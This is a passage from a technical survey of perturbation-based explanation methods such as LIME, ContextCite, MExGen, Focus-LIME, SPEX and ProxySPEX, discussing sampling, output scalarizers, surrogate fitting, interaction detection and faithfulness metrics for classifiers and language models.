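where $r$ is the typical size of the misfit and $n$ is the number of queries. In the example with two copies of a fact, $r$ is 0.25. The standard error is therefore 0.05 with 100 queries and 0.025 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many. The eight irrelevant sentences pick up errors of the same size, and some will appear to matter a little.

An input with ten units has only 1,024 masks, so querying all of them eliminates sampling error and takes fewer queries than LIME's default of 5,000 random samples. For long inputs, theory offers little practical guidance. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proves that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. But the number of samples its proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth $\nu$,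 so the bound doesn't show whether 5,000 samples are enough.

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to its weights. In their version of the kernel, with 20 regions and a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, a picture with one region missing has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with half its regions missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME keeps or removes each region with equal probability, so among 16,384 sampled masks, the expected number with at most one region missing is about a third. Nearly all the samples have almost no weight, so the penalty on large coefficients dominates the regression and pulls the scores towards zero.

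Tan and colleagues move the kernel into the sampler. The sampler keeps each region with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, independently of the others, and all samples have equal weight. They prove that this gives the same scores as LIME and needs far fewer samples.

It is less clear how far the diagnosis applies to LIME in practice. The tiny weights arise because Tan and colleagues measure distance by counting missing regions, whereas Kleinlein and colleagues report that the original implementation uses cosine distance. With cosine distance and the same $\sigma$, a picture with half its regions missing has a weight of about 0.25, so vanishing weights could not explain the instability. The new sampler also does not help if the kernel is far too narrow. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it would alter a 20-region picture in only about two of every million draws. A setting of $\sigma = 1$ is usable, because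 the sampler then keeps each region with a probability of 73%.

Fixing the random seed makes the explainer draw the same masks every time. Sokol and colleagues call this the only way to get reproducible explanations from a random sampler. It lets others check a published explanation, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. Another seed would have given different scores, and readers can't tell from one run how different. Running the explainer with several seeds and reporting the spread of each score shows this, but takes several times as much computation.

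A fixed seed also doesn't prevent other kinds of instability. Knab and colleagues count an explanation as unstable if it changes a great deal after a minor change to the input or the model, and adding one word to a text changes the masks even under the same seed. The explainer's seed also doesn't control the randomness in a black-box language model that samples its answers.

Kernel width also affects the scores, regardless of the number of samples. In one example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the word "came" had a negative score at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive score at widths above 0.2. More queries would make each score more precise but wouldn't show which sign to believe, because the two widths define different neighbourhoods.

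With large language models, most of the computation goes into queries. For a document of 98 sentences, LIME makes 5,000 queries by default, C-LIME makes 980 (ten per sentence), and leave-one-out makes 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 for such a document. They can use fewer queries than sentences because only a few sentences usually affect a given statement, and their regression favours solutions with few non-zero scores. Using 64, 128 or 256 queries could improve the scores. If many sentences each contributed a little, 32 queries would probably be too few.

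### More realistic samples

Many proposals try to choose better samples rather than more samples. Kleinlein and colleagues, who made an early attempt at realistic samples with blurred and noisy image regions, also changed how much each altered picture counts in the regression, regardless of how it was made. They did this by replacing cosine distance with MS-SSIM, a measure designed to match how similar two pictures look to people.

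They tested the idea on a vision transformer, using 25 pictures and copies distorted by noise, blur or a change of contrast. For every type of distortion and every sampler, the explanations of a clean picture and its distorted copy were closer on average with MS-SSIM weights than with cosine distance. Matching the sampler to the distortion had helped somewhat with cosine distance, but gave no consistent benefit with MS-SSIM. Unfaithful explanations can also be close in this way, since a method that returned the same scores for every picture would do perfectly on this test.

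Knab and colleagues collected dozens of LIME variants, many of which change the sampler. They include the following:

- DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses real examples near the explained one.
- ALIME and SEGAL use neural networks trained to reproduce or generate realistic data.
- US-LIME generates samples first and then concentrates on those near the decision boundary.
- S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.
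- SS-LIME replaces words with others of similar meaning.

Only SS-LIME and AttentionLIME were made specifically for text. AttentionLIME uses a model's attention weights to narrow the search. Replacing words with near-synonyms keeps sentences fluent, but it can hide a word's importance, as can filling in words with a language model.

It is hard to say which variants work best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for half the methods, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME.

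### Narrowing the neighbourhood of a long text

Word-level explanations of long documents strain all of these schemes. A contract of 6,000 words has 6,000 scores to estimate, and 1,000 queries supply only 1,000 equations. Even that many queries would make the model read about three million words if each one removed half of the text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a cheaper language model to decide which part of the document deserves the expensive queries. The procedure has two phases:

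1. LIME scores the paragraphs with the cheap model, and only the highest-scoring ones go forward. The method splits these into smaller units, scores them again with the cheap model, and repeats this until the remaining text is short enough.
2. Every word outside that text stays in place. Inside it, each word stays with a probability of one half. The expensive model processes these altered documents, and a weighted linear regression gives the final scores.

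The model used to select words affects only which words can receive a score. The scores describe how the model being explained behaves when the rest of the document is present.

Liu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper). They removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. These are the results with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the cheap model:

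| Documents | Explained model | Drop after 10 words | After 50 words | After 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | GPT-4o | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 |
| Contracts | DeepSeek V3 | 0.164 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| Papers | GPT-4o | 0.102 | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| Papers | DeepSeek V3 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.375 |

Ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples scored zero in every case, and so did explanations computed entirely on the cheap model with 10,000 samples. Both baselines rated all the words at once, so the second result shows that the cheap model alone fails without first narrowing down the words, but not how it would do with that step. Scores of exactly zero in every case are also odd for an average change in probability, since removing even irrelevant words usually shifts the output slightly.

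A version without the cheap model did about as well as the full method, with a drop of 0.761 after 100 words for GPT-4o on contracts. Liu and colleagues describe this version inconsistently, saying in one place that the expensive model does the narrowing and in another that there is no narrowing. The first description fits the results better, because without narrowing the method would be much the same as the LIME baseline that scored zero. If so, the gain comes from narrowing, and using the cheap model for that step lowers the cost.

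Narrowing also seemed to help with short texts. On film reviews averaging 228 words, Liu and colleagues fixed the least important words one at a time and compared the best resulting neighbourhood with the original. The drop in probability was 11.4% larger on average, in relative terms, and 32.2% larger when they removed ten words. These figures are probably too favourable, because Liu and colleagues used the drop itself to pick the best neighbourhood. A user without that information would have to guess where to stop.

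On the contracts, they also compared the top-ranked words with passages that lawyers had marked as evidence. When the method selected twice as many words as the lawyers had marked, it found 91% of the marked words. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because the model may have relied on something other than what the lawyers considered relevant.

Like MExGen's coarse-to-fine scoring, Focus-LIME cannot recover text that its first phase discards. If a clause affects the output of the model being explained but not that of the model used in the first phase, the clause stays fixed and never gets a score. Fixing one copy of a repeated clause can also bring the other copy's scores close to zero.

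### Comparing one sampler with another

Laugel and colleagues argued that LIME's tabular surrogates follow the overall shape of a classifier but miss its local details. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and plotted LIME's linear boundary for three predictions. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points.

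Their alternative is to sample around the nearest decision boundary instead of the explained point. The method searches a growing sphere around the explained point until it finds a point that the classifier labels differently, then draws the training sample uniformly from a small sphere around that new point. The explanation therefore covers what separates the explained point from the nearest one of another class, rather than what affects the output at the explained point. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* points out that a single boundary point may not be enough, since the boundary can lie in several directions from the explained point.

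Laugel and colleagues measured how well each surrogate matched the classifier's decisions in a small sphere around the explained point. On four real datasets, their method's average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, and LIME's from 0.64 to 0.86. LIME with a narrower kernel did little better, at 0.67 to 0.87. On the half-moons dataset, however, the narrower kernel raised LIME's score from 0.89 to 0.96, close to their method's 0.97.

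Sokol and colleagues objected that the experiments ran LIME without discretisation, the step that sorts numbers into bins. Laugel and colleagues say they used the standard library with default settings unless otherwise stated, but their plots support the objection. The plots show LIME's boundaries as sloping straight lines, which a surrogate could not produce if its only inputs were whether each number lies in a given bin. The bins also provide part of LIME's locality, because they record whether a sampled value lies in the same range as the original. Without them, LIME's locality comes only from its distance weights.

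The new method therefore differed from the commonly used version of LIME in two modules, the representation and the sampler. The experiment is still informative about samplers for raw numbers, since neither side used bins, but it cannot show that the new sampler improves on the common version. It also has no direct bearing on text, where masks are unavoidable.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues controlled more of the design when they compared C-LIME with the version of LIME in Captum, a library of explanation tools. They gave both methods the same units and the same numerical output to explain, and allowed Captum's version at least as many queries as C-LIME. But C-LIME also replaces LIME's distance weights and drops the penalty on coefficients, so measuring the effect of its limit on removed units would require changing that limit alone.

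## Turning the output into a number and fitting the surrogate

After the queries, an explanation method has a list of masks and the black-box model's output for each one. Fitting a surrogate requires a single number for each output. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class. As Sokol and colleagues note, a regression on probabilities can explain only one class at a time, so the user has to pick one, usually the class the model predicted. If the model returns only a label, the surrogate can be a classifier instead.

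### Probability, log-probability and logit

A probability $p$ can enter the regression unchanged, as its logarithm $\log p$, or as its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the logarithm of the odds. All three scales put outputs in the same order but space them differently. Suppose a model's answer depends on two sentences in a document, and each sentence multiplies the odds of that answer by 16:

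| Sentences kept | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Either one | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.985 | −0.02 | 4.16 |

On the logit scale, each sentence adds 2.77 whether or not the other is present, so a linear surrogate fits exactly. On the probability scale, the first sentence adds 0.60 and the second only 0.185, because the probability cannot go above 1. The log-probability has a ceiling too. A surrogate fitted to probabilities or log-probabilities would therefore encounter an interaction that comes only from the choice of scale.

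In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the linear surrogate to logits because logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better than the 0 to 1 range of probabilities. When Sokol and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to a random forest's probabilities, some of the surrogate's predictions fell outside that range.

The logit also has drawbacks. It stretches differences near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although few users would care about the first. The scores are also harder to interpret, since a score of 2.77 means that the odds are 16 times higher, and the corresponding change in probability depends on its starting value.

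A change of scale cannot remove every interaction. In "The film was not bad", the word "bad" raises the output when "not" is present and lowers it when "not" is absent. All three scales preserve order, so removing "not" changes the sign of the effect of "bad" on every scale.

### Scoring generated text

A language model that writes a summary returns text, so the method needs a scalarizer, a function that turns the text into one number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues introduced the term and compared several scalarizers in MExGen. Their first choice, when the model's probabilities are available, is the average log-probability of the original output:

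$$S(x;\,y^o, f) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\big(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t},\, x;\, f\big).$$

Here $y^o$ is the text that the model $f$ generated for the full input, $\ell$ is the length of $y^o$ in tokens, and $x$ is an altered input. The method feeds $x$ and $y^o$ to the model and records the probability of each token in $y^o$ given $x$ and the preceding tokens of $y^o$, without generating new text. When $y^o$ is a single token, the formula reduces to the log-probability of a class.

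Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the average so that long and short outputs are comparable, and use logarithms because log-probabilities tend to be closer to a linear function of the input. The scalarizer needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but some services return only the few most probable tokens, and an original token may no longer be among them after a large change to the input.

ContextCite uses the probability of the whole statement, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.000014. At that size the logit and the log-probability are almost identical, so the choice between them matters mainly for short answers. ContextCite also does not divide by length, so longer statements tend to get larger scores. In one of its examples, a sentence in a news article about a gambling firm scores 34.3 for one sentence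 of the summary. Dividing all of a statement's scores by its length would not change their ranking, but raw scores are not comparable across statements of different lengths.

When the original output is held fixed, the number measures how probable its exact wording is, so it falls both when the model would now contradict the original and when it would merely rephrase it. Averaging over tokens can also hide a change in the one token that matters. If the log-probability of a date falls by 4 and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.67 in a six-token answer but only 0.08 in a fifty-token one.

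The earlier part of the output can also hide a dependence on the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during every query. Removing the birth year from the document may therefore barely change the probability of the second sentence, in which case no source gets a high score even though the age ultimately comes from the document.

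### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. The method then has to let the model write a new output $y$ for each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original output $y^o$. MExGen offers several measures, each of which relies on a second model:

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new output with the original | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
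| Embedding similarity | Turns each text into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them | Small changes of fact in otherwise similar texts |
| BERTScore | Matches the tokens of the two texts by the similarity of their vectors in context | A wrong number or name that resembles the right one |
| BARTScore | Computes how probable the original is for a second model that receives the new output | Claims that the new output adds |
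| Entailment | Computes the log-odds that one text follows from the other | Differences in wording, and omissions if it tests one direction only |

Suppose the original output is "The train leaves at nine from platform four". If the altered input produces "The train leaves at ten from platform four", embedding similarity and BERTScore may both stay high because only one word is different. If it produces "The train leaves at nine", testing only whether the original entails the new output would miss the lost platform number. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues test entailment in both directions and take the geometric mean of the two probabilities. BARTScore can miss added information instead, because a second model can probably recover the original from a longer output that contains it, even if the extra part is false.

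All four measures also miss changes in probability that do not alter the text. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "nine" from 0.95 to 0.55, a model that always picks the most probable word still writes "nine", and the sentence gets a score of zero. If the model samples its words instead, the output, and therefore the score, can change even when the input does not.

The choice of scalarizer affects the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the units of each input under different scalarizers and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. The rankings from BERTScore and a summarisation-based variant of BARTScore had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on questions about a paragraph. The rankings from log-probabilities clearly differed from all the others, though on the summaries those from BERTScore were the closest.

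These experiments also tested BARTScore and its variant as separate scalarizers, and the two gave almost the same rankings. This is weak evidence that the method is robust, because both scalarizers used the same second model.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where available, since explanations based on them did well under several measures of output change. But when the researchers asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanation better accounted for a summary, more chose the one based on BERTScore, by 54.5% to 35.2% with C-LIME scores and by 60.2% to 34.1% with L-SHAP scores. The participants could not observe what the model's output depended on, so their choices measure plausibility.

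A user can also choose a number that answers a narrower question. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why the language model GPT-4o mini got a puzzle wrong, so they explained the logit of the correct answer, "true", which the model rarely gave. Words that helped the model therefore had positive scores, and words that misled it had negative scores.

### Least squares and the LASSO

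Once each output is a number, the simplest way to fit a linear surrogate is weighted least squares, as in KernelSHAP. If the sample includes every mask with equal weight, a unit's score is the average output over the masks that keep it minus the average over the masks that remove it. This difference is the unit's Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but weights every combination of the other units equally.

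Least squares needs at least as many distinct masks as unknowns, because with fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly. C-LIME meets this condition with ten queries per unit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add no penalty, so that they can score and rank every unit.

The LASSO resolves this by favouring solutions in which many scores are exactly zero. Unlike LIME, which uses it only to choose units, ContextCite uses its coefficients directly. The ContextCite algorithm has six steps:

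1. Split the documents into $d$ sentences and choose a statement in the model's response.
2. Draw a mask $v_i$ by keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability.
3. Join the kept sentences, give them to the model with the user's question, and compute the probability $f(v_i)$ of the original statement.
4. Convert the probability to a logit, $y_i = \log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ pairs of masks and logits.
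6. Fit a linear surrogate with the LASSO and return its coefficients as the scores of the sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the LASSO in scikit-learn, a standard software library, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - b - w^\top v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where $w$ holds the scores, $b$ is the intercept and $\lambda = 0.01$. For a truly linear model and a large number of masks, this penalty moves each score towards zero by $4\lambda$, or 0.04, and turns any smaller score into zero. On the logit scale, 0.04 corresponds to a change of about 4% in the odds, so the penalty discards only very small effects.

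In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' main example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite made 32 queries, which gave 32 equations for 99 unknowns (98 scores and an intercept). The LASSO still found two sentences that accounted for most of the response. When the researchers plotted the predicted logits against the real ones, the points fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. The effect of removing both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate was enough.

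The theory behind the small number of queries comes from sparse regression. If only $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, and each mask includes each sentence independently with probability one half, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$. Doubling the number of sentences that matter doubles the number of queries needed, but going from 98 sentences in total to 980 raises it by only about half.

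Cohen-Wang and colleagues support the assumption of a small $k$ with data from news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They called a sentence relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of the statement by at least a factor of two, and usually found only a few. This leave-one-out test misses sentences whose content appears twice, so the real $k$ may be larger in repetitive documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect words to be less suitable than sentences, since a statement may depend on many words and words interact more strongly.

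Explaining a response with 32 queries takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it. But the same queries can be reused for every statement in the response, so explaining a second statement takes little more.

In ContextCite, a sentence can support the answer and still get a low score. If the model learned a fact in training, removing the sentence that states the fact may have no effect. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly named the party of an Australian politician, but no sentence scored above 0.039. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the article may have stated it several times, and the scores alone do not show which.

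### Decision trees

A decision tree gives conditions instead of scores, so it suits a different kind of question from a linear surrogate. Sokol and colleagues compare this to the difference between asking "Why class A?" and "Why class A and not B?", and recommend choosing the surrogate according to the question.

To fit a tree, an algorithm finds the unit whose presence best separates high outputs from low ones and divides the masks into two groups by whether they keep that unit. It then repeats this within each group. Each path through the finished tree is a list of conditions, and the prediction at the end is the average output of the masks that satisfy them.

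Sokol and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate and a tree surrogate around one point in a dataset of two interlocking half-moons, using the raw coordinates $x$ and $y$. The linear surrogate gave the coefficients −1.10 and 0.69. The tree gave rules, such as predicting the blue class when $x \le 0.265$ or $y > 0.609$, and followed the curved boundary much more closely. They chose the point to make this contrast visible, so the example doesn't show how often a tree is much better.

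Each split in a tree divides the data, so with 32 queries, three levels of splits leave only about four masks per group. Trees also represent sums inefficiently. If ten words each add a different amount to the output, a tree needs up to 1,024 end points to express what a linear surrogate expresses with ten scores and an intercept.

### An interaction that a linear surrogate misses

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to illustrate the limits of linear scores. A good sentiment classifier should rate it as positive, although "never" and "fails" are both negative words on their own. Suppose the classifier returns the following positive scores (the numbers are invented):

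| Words kept | Positive score | Linear surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 too low |
| Only "never" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 too high |
| Only "fails" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 too high |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 too low |

The average score is 0.55 with "never" and 0.35 without it, so its weight is 0.2. The averages for "fails" are 0.50 and 0.40, so its weight is 0.1. The intercept is 0.30. These weights equal the Shapley values, as they always do with two units when all four masks count equally, but the two usually differ with three or more units. Leave-one-out gives much higher scores, 0.8 for "never" and 0.7 for "fails".

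All these methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although either word on its own lowers the classifier's output. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that each word is mildly or strongly positive. The linear surrogate also predicts that removing both words would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.3, whereas the classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

Adding one term for the two words together makes the fit exact. If $a$ is 1 when "never" is present and $b$ is 1 when "fails" is present, then

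$$f(a,b) = 0.6 - 0.4\,a - 0.5\,b + 1.2\,ab.$$

Each word now has a negative weight, which is its effect when the other is absent, and the product term of 1.2 applies only when both are present. This describes a double negative much better.

Sentences can interact too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence changes the meaning of the third, because "he" then refers to John.

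In a longer text, nobody knows beforehand which units interact. A simple solution is to include a term for every combination up to some size and use the LASSO to select among them. But a 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and about 79 million combinations of up to five. According to Kang and colleagues, existing methods of this kind could handle only about 20 units.

### How SPEX finds interactions

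SPEX (Spectral Explainer) searches for important combinations without listing them all. It first rewrites the model's output as a Fourier expansion over masks:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle}\, F(k).$$

Each $k$ is a set of units, and $\langle m, k\rangle$ is the number of units in that set that the mask $m$ keeps. The coefficient $F(k)$ therefore counts positively when the mask keeps an even number of them and negatively when it keeps an odd number. For the example, the expansion is

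$$f = 0.45 - 0.10\,(-1)^a - 0.05\,(-1)^b + 0.30\,(-1)^{a+b}.$$

The constant, which is the average of the four outputs, is the largest term, and the term for both words is the second largest. Other scores follow from the coefficients by fixed formulas. For example, multiplying a single-word coefficient by −2 gives the least-squares weight, so −0.10 becomes 0.2. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the product term, 1.2.

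Kang and colleagues prefer this Fourier expansion to product terms because it is less sensitive to noise. The product term for four units adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so their errors accumulate, and an earlier algorithm based on product terms failed in practice for this reason. A Fourier coefficient averages outputs, so random errors tend to cancel.

The expansion of an input with $n$ units has $2^n$ coefficients. To find the important ones, SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a few units. It designs its masks in two stages.

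In the first stage, SPEX ties units together at random, so that several appear and disappear as one. With its usual settings, this leaves 256 different masks, too few to separate all the coefficients. The coefficients therefore fall into 256 groups, and SPEX can measure only the sum of each group. But if large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one large coefficient, and the group's sum is close to that coefficient's value.

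The second stage identifies the set of units behind that value. SPEX repeats the queries after flipping a chosen group of units, making present units absent and absent units present. The measured coefficient changes sign exactly when its set contains an odd number of the flipped units, so each repetition reveals one bit about the set.

A few repetitions can be enough to identify the words a coefficient belongs to. Suppose it belongs to a single word out of 1,000, and each word has a ten-digit binary number. If we flip all words whose first digit is 1, then all words whose second digit is 1, and so on, the coefficient changes sign only when its own word is flipped, so the ten results give that word's number. This simple code is ambiguous for combinations of several words, so SPEX uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code originally designed to recover messages from noisy channels. It identifies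 sets of up to $t$ units with about $t \log n$ repetitions, and Kang and colleagues set $t = 5$. For smaller sets, the spare repetitions help average out noise.

SPEX decodes each group with a standard algorithm for BCH codes. It does the grouping and decoding under three different random patterns, so two large coefficients that fall into the same group under one pattern will probably be in different groups under another. Once SPEX finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other groups that contain it, which may leave another coefficient alone in its group. It continues until the estimates stop changing.

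The total number of queries is about $3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log n$. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts this at roughly 20,000 for 100 units. Using 1,000 units increases the number by only about half, but even 20,000 queries are far too many for most uses of a large language model.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoding can fail if large coefficients are not rare, because too many of them then share a group. They report that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the possible coefficients in their surrogates are non-zero. This is weak evidence that large coefficients are rare, because a text of 400 words has about $10^{120}$ possible coefficients, and no algorithm could return more than a minute share of them. The surrogate's accuracy on new masks is better evidence.

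The puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini shows what the extra terms can add. In this variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the classic version of the puzzle. The interaction is consistent with that idea, but it doesn't explain why the four words together pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

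### How ProxySPEX uses boosted trees

ProxySPEX aims to find the same kind of interaction with fewer queries by also assuming hierarchy, which means that if a combination of units has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets should too. A search can then start with single words and build up to pairs and triples, without checking every combination.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and query the model on each.
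2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the masks and outputs. These are a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and their predictions add up.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the original data, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

The third step is exact and requires no queries to the language model. Suppose a tree splits on a unit $i$. Let $L$ be the part of the tree for masks without the unit, $R$ the part for masks with it, and $m_i$ a number that is 1 if the mask keeps the unit and 0 if not. The whole tree is then

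$$\tfrac{1}{2}(L+R) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^{m_i}(L-R).$$

Applying this rule from the leaves of the tree back to its root gives all the tree's coefficients. A tree for the "never fails" example splits first on "never" and then on "fails". Its output is $0.35 + 0.25\,(-1)^b$ without "never" and $0.55 - 0.35\,(-1)^b$ with it. Combining the two gives 0.45, −0.10, −0.05 and 0.30, the same coefficients as before. The boosted model is the sum of its trees, so each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of the trees.

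Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units. They report that ProxySPEX can match the fit of SPEX with roughly a tenth of the queries.

Their evidence for hierarchy comes from a measure they call the direct subset rate. Make a list $T$ of the $k$ combinations with the largest coefficients. For each combination $S$ on the list, remove one unit at a time and check whether the remaining set is also on the list. If $c(S)$ of these checks succeed, the rate is the average share of successes:

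$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{S \in T} \frac{c(S)}{|S|}.$$

The empty set, which stands for the constant, counts as 1. If the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, unit 1, unit 2 and the pair of units 1 and 3, the first three each count as 1. The pair counts as ½ because unit 3 is not on the list by itself, so the rate is 7/8.

Butler and colleagues computed this rate for 20 inputs from two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, and it was above 80% throughout. They obtained the coefficients from SPEX, after giving it enough queries to imitate the model closely. SPEX does not assume hierarchy, so the high rate is not an artefact of using trees.

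Still, a rate of 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single word always counts as 1 as long as the constant is on the list. If 60% of the terms were single words and the rest were pairs with only one of their two words on the list, the rate would be 80%. The two tasks also used DistilBERT and CLIP, which are encoders and do not generate text, so this measurement does not show whether hierarchy holds for large generative models.

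The "never fails" example shows why the assumption matters. Splitting on "never" alone removes only about a tenth of the squared variation in the outputs, while a second split on "fails" removes the rest. A tree that chooses its splits one at a time finds the interaction only because "never" has a small effect of its own. If the output were 0.9 with both words or neither, and 0.1 with just one, a first split on either word would bring no improvement, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing one. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. SPEX does not need single words to have an effect, so it is the safer choice in such cases if the user can run the queries it needs.

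### When a list of terms becomes too long

Adding terms can make a surrogate more accurate but harder to understand. In the "never fails" example, one extra term turns a misleading explanation into a good one. But for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to match the fit of its full set of coefficients. That is too many to take in at a glance, and the terms are also harder to interpret than ordinary scores.

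A linear surrogate gives each word a score, which is the predicted effect of removing that word. To get the same prediction from an expansion of 200 terms, a reader has to find every term that contains the word and work out each term's sign from the other words present. Finding the group of words whose joint removal should change the output most also takes more than sorting a list. Butler and colleagues find it by solving an integer program, a type of optimisation problem.

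Converting the Fourier expansion into product terms makes each term easier to read but can increase the number of terms. A Fourier term for five words contributes to the products for all 32 subsets of those words, so 200 such terms could become as many as 6,400 products.

Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand is slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Both teams call for better visualisations.

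A practical test of whether an explanation is useful is whether a reader can use it to predict what would happen if a particular word were removed. There is no fixed limit on the number of terms, but a handful of sentence scores or a few interactions between familiar words will often pass this test, while 200 overlapping terms will not. At that length, the surrogate is better thought of as a copy of the model that takes less compute to run, which a computer can query to answer specific questions.

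A common compromise is to fit many terms and show only the largest few. But a good fit with 200 terms does not mean that the five shown fit well, because the other 195 may contribute much of the accuracy. Anyone who shows a shortened list should therefore measure how well that list alone predicts the model's output.

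## How faithfulness is scored

Testing how well an explanation predicts a model's output requires querying the model on more altered copies of the input. A metric therefore involves the same four choices as an explainer: a removal operator, a set of masks, a number to take from each output, and a way to summarise the results. The main difference is that an explainer summarises the results as one score per unit, while a metric summarises them as one grade for the whole explanation.

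These choices can decide which explainer scores higher. Covert and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits, then removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how much the network's error grew, with a larger increase counting as better. They compared two sets of Shapley values. One explainer replaced missing pixels with zeros, and the other used a second network trained to imitate the original when pixels are missing. When the metric also used zeros, the zeros explainer scored 10.29 and the other 4.44. When the metric used the second network, the zeros explainer scored 0.47 and the other 3.15. The explanations were the same in both tests, and each time the explainer that shared the metric's removal operator scored higher.

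A faithfulness metric can use an explanation in two ways. To measure surrogate fidelity, a researcher draws masks at random and checks whether the explanation predicts the model's outputs. In a removal test, the explanation's ranking determines which masks to query, and the grade depends only on the model's outputs for those masks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalizes one common removal test this way, with the explanation affecting only the distribution of altered inputs and the drop in output as the quantity to average. An explanation can therefore do well on a removal test even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

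### Predicting the output on new masks

Let $f(v)$ be the black-box model's output for the mask $v$, $\hat f(v)$ the surrogate's prediction, and $\bar f$ the average output. Kang and colleagues evaluate SPEX with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_v \big(f(v)-\hat f(v)\big)^2}{\sum_v \big(f(v)-\bar f\big)^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the surrogate predicts every output exactly. A value of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative value means it does worse. The score is defined over all possible masks, which is impossible to compute for long inputs, so Kang and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 random test masks per input. They call this score "faithfulness", although it measures only how well the surrogate imitates the model on masked inputs.

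$R^2$ compares the errors with the variation in the outputs, so the same errors can give very different values. If a long document repeats its main point many times, random masks may hardly change the output, so even tiny errors can bring $R^2$ close to zero.

The root mean squared error avoids this by leaving out the comparison. For $n$ test masks it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(v_i)-\hat f(v_i)\big)^2}.$$

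Lower scores are better, and zero means perfect predictions. The score has the same units as the output, so it is easy to interpret, but scores for a surrogate of probabilities can't be compared with scores for a surrogate of logits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it more narrowly, to check on held-out masks that the LASSO needs fewer queries than ordinary least squares.

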